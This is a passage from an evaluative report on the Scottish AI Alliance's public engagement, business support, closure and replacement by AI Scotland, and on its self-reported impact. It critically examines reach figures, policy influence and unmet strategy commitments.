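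The closing report claims that "120,000+ children have benefited" from this teaching pack, but The Data Lab gives that number as a maximum, saying the resources are reaching "up to 120,000 children". Neither source explains how the number was calculated.

Scotland has somewhat more than 50,000 children in each primary year, so 120,000 would be over two-thirds of all the pupils the pack is for, a surprisingly large share within months of its release. Most likely, somebody multiplied downloads or teachers by class size. For example, 4,000 downloads and classes of 30 would give exactly 120,000. That is a guess, but any such calculation would include children whose teacher downloaded the pack and never used it. The section on the pack's impact in the Children's Parliament's final report is the obvious place to look for the method. Until someone explains the method, "up to" is the safer wording,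 and "benefited" is too strong.

The work with about 140 children was valuable despite its small scale, because they had months to learn about a difficult subject and adults listened to their conclusions. Few of the Alliance's other activities gave members of the public as much time.

### Art as engagement

The Alliance also used art to get people talking about AI. In December 2022 it launched the Uncanny Machines commission with The New Real, a research group at the University of Edinburgh, and other partners. About 80 artists applied. Five were to receive £1,000 each to develop their ideas, and one would get £15,000 to make the work.

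The winner, Kasia Molga, used AI to explore the journals of her late father, a sailor. The exhibition, *How to Find the Soul of a Sailor*, opened in Edinburgh in December 2024, more than a year later than planned. The Alliance also helped show seven artists' projects in Glasgow in June 2024 and held an event there a year later called "AI Can't Write Symphonies and Neither Can You". Some of the artists at these events were enthusiastic about AI, and others set out to expose its limits.

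### From 35 people to a People's Panel

The Alliance began its engagement with adults by asking how they wanted to be consulted. It commissioned the Democratic Society, which had designed the engagement for the strategy, to run three workshops between November 2022 and January 2023. Eleven people attended in Leith, 16 online and eight in Inverness. They talked about their hopes for AI, such as better healthcare, and their fears, such as job losses and discrimination. They then worked through fictional scenarios with higher and lower stakes, and discussed who should have a say in each and how.

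The Scottish AI Alliance's *Principles to Guide Engagement Around AI For Scotland* gives the four principles that came out of this:

- try to overcome assumptions and biases
- meet people where and how they are
- include a diverse range of people
- let participants trace what decision-makers did with their views

The last is the most demanding, and it is a fair standard for judging what came next. Almost all of the 35 already understood what AI was, which suggests that the workshops reached few of the people who knew least about it.

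The first People's Panel took place two years later. In early 2025 the Alliance set up a Community Advisory Group to guide its engagement work. Health and Social Care Alliance Scotland's *Good Practice in Artificial Intelligence (AI) in healthcare* announced that one member, Peter McDade, had joined through a health and social care charity. The group was still preparing its terms of reference at the time. Members of the group also joined the panels.

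The two panels had much the same format. Members of the public applied through a form, and the Alliance chose the participants. It offered them £150 for the day and covered travel and accommodation for those who needed it. Participants heard short presentations on how AI works, discussed its uses with experts in the room, and could join online sessions before and after. Facilitators ran the discussions and notetakers recorded them.

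Paying participants a fee matters, because otherwise only people who can afford an unpaid day will come. But the Alliance chose from volunteers, and people who apply to spend a day discussing AI are not typical of the public. The panels can show what interested people think once they've learned more, but not what share of Scots would agree. The closing report describes the participants as diverse but does not give their number.

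#### Climate

The first panel met in Edinburgh on 26 March 2025, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Join our People's Panel on AI & Climate*. Design students from the Glasgow School of Art had spent three months making exhibits for it. *Exploring Future Transitions of Generative AI in the Climate Crisis Through Design* (McAra, 2025) describes a "water for words" device that showed how much water a ChatGPT exchange uses. A tool modelled on an abacus let people mark how much they knew about AI's environmental impact and how much say they felt they had. Another team made a "decision tree" for talking about AI with farming communities.

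The exhibits gave participants something concrete to argue about, which is hard to do with the energy use of a distant data centre. They also framed the subject, because much of the students' work was about making people aware of AI's environmental harms. It would not be very surprising if the panel left more worried about them.

A key recommendation was to look at the whole system when judging AI's effect on the climate. The Alliance used the findings in its own micro-course and web resources on the subject, but the closing report lists no climate policy that changed.

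#### Health and care

The second panel met in Glasgow on Saturday 16 August 2025. In *Join our People's AI Panel on Health & Care*, the Scottish AI Alliance promised participants a chance to "shape priorities". This time a policymaker was involved from the start, because the Alliance ran the panel with the government's Digital Health and Care Directorate, which was working on a framework for AI in health and social care.

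A year and a day later, official guidance to the heads of health boards and councils referred to the panel. *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026), written on behalf of the NHS, local government and the councils' digital office, recommended that anyone thinking of buying an AI scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the notes, consider the public's views on these tools. It summarised the Alliance's research as showing that people are most willing to accept AI in health and care when it has a clear benefit, they are told what happens to their information, and humans keep a real check on decisions.

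This is the clearest sign of the Alliance's public engagement in policy. Tom Wilkinson, the government's Chief Data Officer, goes further in the closing report, saying that the panels and the work with children "directly influenced policy". The guidance doesn't fully support that claim, because the Alliance's research is one of 17 entries in a table of sources, several of which make the same points about transparency and human judgement. The government's interim position on scribes also dates from July 2025, before the panel met.

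Officials passed the views of the participants in Glasgow on to those running the services. It is unclear whether the views changed anyone's mind. The full framework was still unpublished in August 2026 and could still show participants what happened to their advice.

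## The Alliance's closure and the assessments of its reach, 2024 to 2026

While running the People's Panels, the Alliance also put more effort into helping businesses adopt AI. Ministers increasingly wanted this, and it became the main purpose of the programme that replaced the Alliance in 2026.

### The Playbook and the workshops

The Scottish AI Playbook's website went live in 2022. The Alliance kept changing the guide afterwards, and narrowed its audience from anyone curious about AI to organisations taking their first steps. The Alliance's closing report dates the Playbook's launch to October 2024, but its Impact Report more accurately calls the October 2024 event a relaunch.

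The new Playbook had a main guide to adopting AI, a shorter introduction with step-by-step advice, a glossary and a six-stage "maturity framework" for companies to measure themselves against. It also had case studies from Scottish firms and the Financial Times, and 23 resources from 16 partners, including the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The Scottish AI Alliance told businesses that not adopting AI could be "a perfectly valid business decision".

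By the time of the Impact Report in 2025, people had downloaded the main guide 642 times, the glossary 228 times and the introduction 183 times, in a country with more than 300,000 small and medium-sized businesses. Some people will have read the material online without downloading it, and the website had received more than 15,000 visits by 2026. Even so, the Alliance exaggerated when it called the Playbook "indispensable" and its resources "ubiquitous".

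The Alliance also ran six workshops in 2024–25 for more than 200 businesses and other organisations. It learned from small firms that funding and technical help existed but were hard to find, so it compiled a directory of more than 50 agencies, consultancies, training providers and universities. The directory was a sensible and inexpensive response, though the closing report does not record how many firms used it.

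In September 2025 the government launched a programme worth nearly £1 million to help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. It offered consultancy and grants, according to the Scottish Government's *Embracing the economic potential of AI*. The Alliance helped deliver the programme, along with The Data Lab and Scotland's three enterprise agencies, the public bodies that support business growth. The Alliance's main contribution was the rural workshops of January 2026, which avoided jargon and focused on practical advice for beginners.

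The Scottish Government reported in March 2026 that more than 500 firms had "engaged" with the programme. More than 160 had received hands-on help, mentoring or money to explore an idea, and over 80 had identified early uses for AI. One of the firms, EGG Lighting, estimated that AI had saved it £40,000 to £60,000. The government chose this example, so it shows a possible saving rather than a typical one.

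### "A reordering of priorities"

At the end of the closing report, Steph Wright and Jeremy Darot, the government's head of AI and data science, described the change as "not a rejection of ethics, but a reordering of priorities". They attributed it to global pressures, political cycles and the urgency of making Scotland and the UK competitive. They also suggested that anyone who talks about growth should ask "for whom?".

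The government's reasons were mostly economic. Rhona Allison of Scottish Enterprise said at the launch of the small-business programme that three quarters of Scotland's small and medium-sized firms were not using AI and had no plans to adopt it soon. In a letter to MSPs, Lochhead (2025) quoted the government's commitment to make Scotland a "supplier/creator of AI, and not just a consumer". The 2026 strategy adds that home-grown companies would keep skilled jobs in the country and help it control sensitive data.

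The forecasts behind this are unreliable. Research for Scottish Enterprise put AI's potential boost to annual output by 2035 at between £2.74 billion and £19.33 billion, a sevenfold range. By March 2026 the Scottish Government was using a figure above that range. Its *Harnessing the benefits of AI* said the AI sector "could be worth £23 billion" by 2035. In August the government used the same number for the extra annual output that AI could generate across the whole economy, which is a different quantity.

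### AI Scotland takes over

Kate Forbes and Richard Lochhead launched the 2026 strategy on 20 March at the Edinburgh Futures Institute, in front of more than 180 people. It was their last public appearance as ministers before they stood down at the May election, according to The Data Lab's *New AI Strategy launched at Edinburgh Futures Institute* (2026). Gillian Docherty, the Alliance's first chair, led one of the panels.

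The strategy's purpose is to use AI for "responsible and inclusive growth". The Scottish Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* describes it as keeping the principles of trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI while "adding a stronger focus on economic growth". The page also misdates the first strategy to 2022.

The new strategy created a body called AI Scotland to deliver it, although the handover had begun much earlier. FutureScot's *National Robotarium stands ready to support new AI Scotland programme* reported that ministers had announced AI Scotland in their annual plan for 2025–26, and the small-business programme was its first project. Lochhead promised MSPs an action plan by the end of 2025, but it was published in March as part of the strategy.

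The Data Lab was the Scottish Government's only formal partner in the Alliance, but in AI Scotland it is one of several, alongside the enterprise agencies and ScotlandIS, the trade body for digital technology companies. The government also promised an independent Expert Advisory Board to evaluate the programme. If the board proves independent, oversight will be better than in the Alliance's last years, when the two partners formally oversaw their own work.

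Six experts guided the new strategy as the AI sub-group of the Scottish Technology Council. The Scottish Government's list of them includes Michael Boniface, Georgios Leontidis and Ewa Luger, who had all served in the Alliance's advisory groups.

AI Scotland's future is not settled. The government is due to publish a business case by March 2027 setting out its preferred long-term structure for the body. The options include a non-profit company and a cluster management organisation, which co-ordinates the companies and researchers in one industry. The business case should also cover funding. Ministers therefore launched a five-year strategy before deciding what sort of organisation would deliver most of it or how to pay for it.

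### What happened to the team and its work

The Data Lab's closure notice, *The Scottish AI Alliance*, says only that "activity will transition" to supporting the new strategy and does not mention the staff. The web developer's job, the only one whose terms are public, had a contract that ended with the 2021 strategy, but some of the team may have moved to other work at The Data Lab or in government.

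The Playbook's fate is also unclear. In June 2025 Lochhead told MSPs that the government would consider the Playbook and the Scottish AI Register while planning AI Scotland. The Register survived and remained compulsory. The 2026 strategy promises a standard tool for organisations to check whether they are ready for AI, and refers to an AI Adoption Framework that The Data Lab was developing. The tool and framework would cover many of the same topics as the Playbook and may replace it.

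The strategy promises the public free access to AI learning and a "nationwide engagement programme" to listen to people's concerns, both due by 2027. The Scottish Government's list of ten priority actions includes the engagement programme but does not mention People's Panels or further work with children.

Support for businesses resumed first, in August 2026, when the government announced £1.8 million for a second year of the small-business programme, which opened to firms on 19 August. Business Gateway, a public advice service, joined the enterprise agencies and The Data Lab in delivering it.

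The Scottish Government's announcement, *Supporting businesses to harness AI*, said the first year had "helped more than 1,000" businesses. Less than two weeks before the end of the financial year, the strategy had given half that number, and had described those businesses only as engaged. The strategy may have used old figures, or the government may have started counting more loosely. Either way, the 160 firms that got direct help are a better guide to what the first £1 million bought.

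Ben Macpherson, who announced the £1.8 million as innovation minister, resigned later in August. The Scottish Government's *Alyn Smith joins Government* (2026) named Smith as his successor on 2 September. Smith was the third minister to take on the programme in under six months. In October, a headline in Holyrood's *Alyn Smith* (2026) summed up his view as "Some AI hype is overblown – and some of it isn't".

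By then the argument had moved to data centres. About 6,000 people protested in Edinburgh, and trade unions and environmental groups also objected. On 24 November Hannah Mary Goodlad, the public finance minister, told a conference that people were "rightfully concerned" and that the government had to "take the public with us". *We need to take the public with us on AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported that Goodlad also blamed misinformation and wanted ministers to explain AI's benefits with confidence.

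In March 2025, well before this protest, the Alliance held a one-day panel where members of the public discussed AI's environmental impact. The government then closed the Alliance, its main channel for public discussion of AI, just before it needed one, and the replacement did not have to start until March 2027. It would still be unfair to blame the closure for the backlash, because such a panel could not have settled a dispute over where to build data centres.

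### The Alliance's reports on itself

Most of the evidence about the Alliance comes from five of its own reports: three annual State of AI reports covering 2021 to 2024, the Impact Report for 2024–25 and the closing report of 2026. It is normal for a public programme to report on its own work, but outside checks were weak. Even the mid-term review by the Leadership Group cited the first two State of AI reports.

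The closing report mainly counts activities and audiences:

| Measure over five years | Figure |
|---|---|
| Talks and other speaking engagements | 300+ |
| Newsletter subscribers | 4,000+ |
| LinkedIn followers | 7,000+ |
| Podcast episodes | 46 |
| Podcast downloads (estimated) | 30,000+ |
| Workshops for business audiences | 40+ |
| Events for charities and voluntary organisations | 40+ |

Three hundred talks in five years is more than one a week, which is impressive for such a small team. The podcast averaged about 650 downloads an episode, which is respectable for a specialist programme, but podcast apps often download episodes that nobody plays. Similarly, people may not read a newsletter they receive. The report gives no total audience for the talks and does not compare any of these numbers with a target or a cost.

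The Impact Report went further, claiming that the Alliance had "reached a significant portion of the Scottish population". Its own figures don't support this. It counted 1,500 learners on the Living with AI course since 2023, 811 people at public engagement sessions, 507 registrations for the regional summits and 500 people at talks about the Playbook. That makes about 3,300, or 0.06 per cent of Scotland's population, even if nobody was counted twice. Adding all 17,000 people who had access to the course through an employer or college would still leave the total below 0.5 per cent.

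The best evidence in the reports that the Alliance changed anything is a handful of specific examples; more followers would not show this. Jane Mackinnon of Community Enterprise, which supports charities and social enterprises, said the Alliance's guidance had helped it to develop an AI strategy and policies. The NHS Knowledge Network used the Playbook and glossary as guidance. A follow-up survey of the 200 organisations at the workshops could have shown whether such cases were common.

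DataIQ, a membership organisation for data professionals, gave Wright an award in 2024 for using data and AI for good, and shortlisted Living with AI for another in 2025. This recognition shows that people in the field respected the team's work, but it does not measure the work's effect on the public.

### What was promised and what arrived

The 2021 strategy's actions are a better test than the Alliance's own choice of statistics. These are some of the clearer ones:

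| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Establish the Alliance within 100 days | The Leadership Circle met after 77 days |
| Publish an annual State of AI report | Three reports, followed by two in a different format |
| Produce the Scottish AI Playbook | Website in 2022, relaunch in 2024 |
| Create a register of public bodies' algorithms | Online in 2023, with 22 uses of AI listed by 2025 |
| Encourage people to learn about AI online | A page of links, then a purpose-built course |
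| Public sector AI charter | No mention in the Impact Report or closing report |
| Advocacy and recourse service | No mention in the Impact Report or closing report |

The Alliance and the government delivered most of these in some form. The last two, the charter and the recourse service, are harder to trace, and the Alliance may have dropped them by the time it changed its objectives in 2024.

Their absence matters because they could have given people some protection from bad uses of AI, whereas most of the Alliance's work informed or advised people. The Register explains how to challenge a decision, but someone who has lost out because of an algorithm may need a person to take up their case.

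Patrick Harvie, a Green MSP, made a related criticism at Holyrood, where he told MSPs that the government's AI strategy had "little to say about risk", according to FutureScot. He acknowledged that the strategy endorsed the OECD's principle of continually assessing and managing risks. The 2026 strategy has a section on risks and mitigations.

### What the MSPs found

The Scottish Parliament's Economy and Fair Work Committee took evidence on AI from business leaders, innovators and academics in November 2025. Its convener, Daniel Johnson, sent the findings to Lochhead in January 2026. The findings are a useful outside view, although the committee was looking at AI and the economy and did not set out to evaluate the Alliance.

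The Alliance comes up only once in the findings. Heather Thomson, The Data Lab's chief executive, suggested that the new strategy could build on the Alliance's work and make Scotland a leader in responsible AI. Johnson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Scottish economy*, agreed that Scotland could lead the world in this area. Thomson knew the work well, but was also one of the two officials formally responsible for it.

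Two of the committee's requests suggest that the Alliance's work had made little impression. The MSPs asked how far the government was already using AI, which the Register was meant to show. They also wanted a national forum where public bodies could share good practice. The Alliance already supported one, the Scottish Public Sector AI Task Force, which had about 250 members and published its minutes.

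Sarah Ronald of the design company Nile and Peter Proud of the technology company Forrit described the £1 million in grant funding as "nothing". Both run businesses that work on digital projects, so they have an interest in the matter, but the sum was small for a national programme, at about £3 for each small or medium-sized business in Scotland. The committee called for sustained funding over several years.

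The MSPs also said that support for businesses should "go beyond awareness and training". This was a fair challenge to the Alliance's approach, since a firm can attend a good workshop and still lack the money, data or staff to act on it. But three of the four witness suggestions the committee then listed were still forms of awareness or training, namely free training, leadership programmes and publicity campaigns.

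Lochhead replied on 23 March, three days after launching the new strategy. On business support, he pointed to the renewed adoption programme, a leadership academy and a panel on future jobs. On funding, he said only that the business case due by March 2027 was expected to cover multi-year options.

The committee had wanted organisations to be required to show that they followed an ethical framework. Lochhead offered a framework for the public sector and said the government would encourage others to use it. The reply described the Register as the best overview of the government's own use of AI. On the forum, it promised a new working group and mentioned an existing data network, but it did not mention the Task Force, a group of 250 people that the Alliance had helped to build. The committee had missed the group too, which is understandable if the minister's own officials overlooked it.

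### Why the national figures don't settle it

The closing report says the Alliance "helped move A.I. in Scotland from a niche topic" to something more widely understood and used. National surveys can measure how many businesses use AI, but not how much the Alliance contributed to that use.

The committee cited an official business survey from December 2024 in which 17.6 per cent of Scottish businesses reported using some form of AI. The 2026 strategy cites the same survey series for March 2025, when 61.9 per cent of the small and medium-sized firms that responded said they were not using AI. The two figures cover different groups of businesses, and some firms in the remaining 38.1 per cent may have been unsure, so the figures do not show that use doubled in three months.

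Even a reliable upward trend would have explanations other than the Alliance's work. ChatGPT spread around the world, software companies added AI to products that businesses already used, and the enterprise agencies had their own advisers. The relaunched Playbook was only about two months old at the time of the December 2024 survey, and a few hundred downloads could not have changed a national percentage much.

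Low use of AI does not prove that the Alliance failed, because a firm that took its advice and sensibly decided against AI would count as a non-user in the survey. To measure its effect on businesses, the Alliance would have needed to compare firms it helped with similar firms it did not, ideally by offering places on an oversubscribed workshop at random. The government could still do this with the small-business programme, which has more money and a promised evaluation at the end of each phase.
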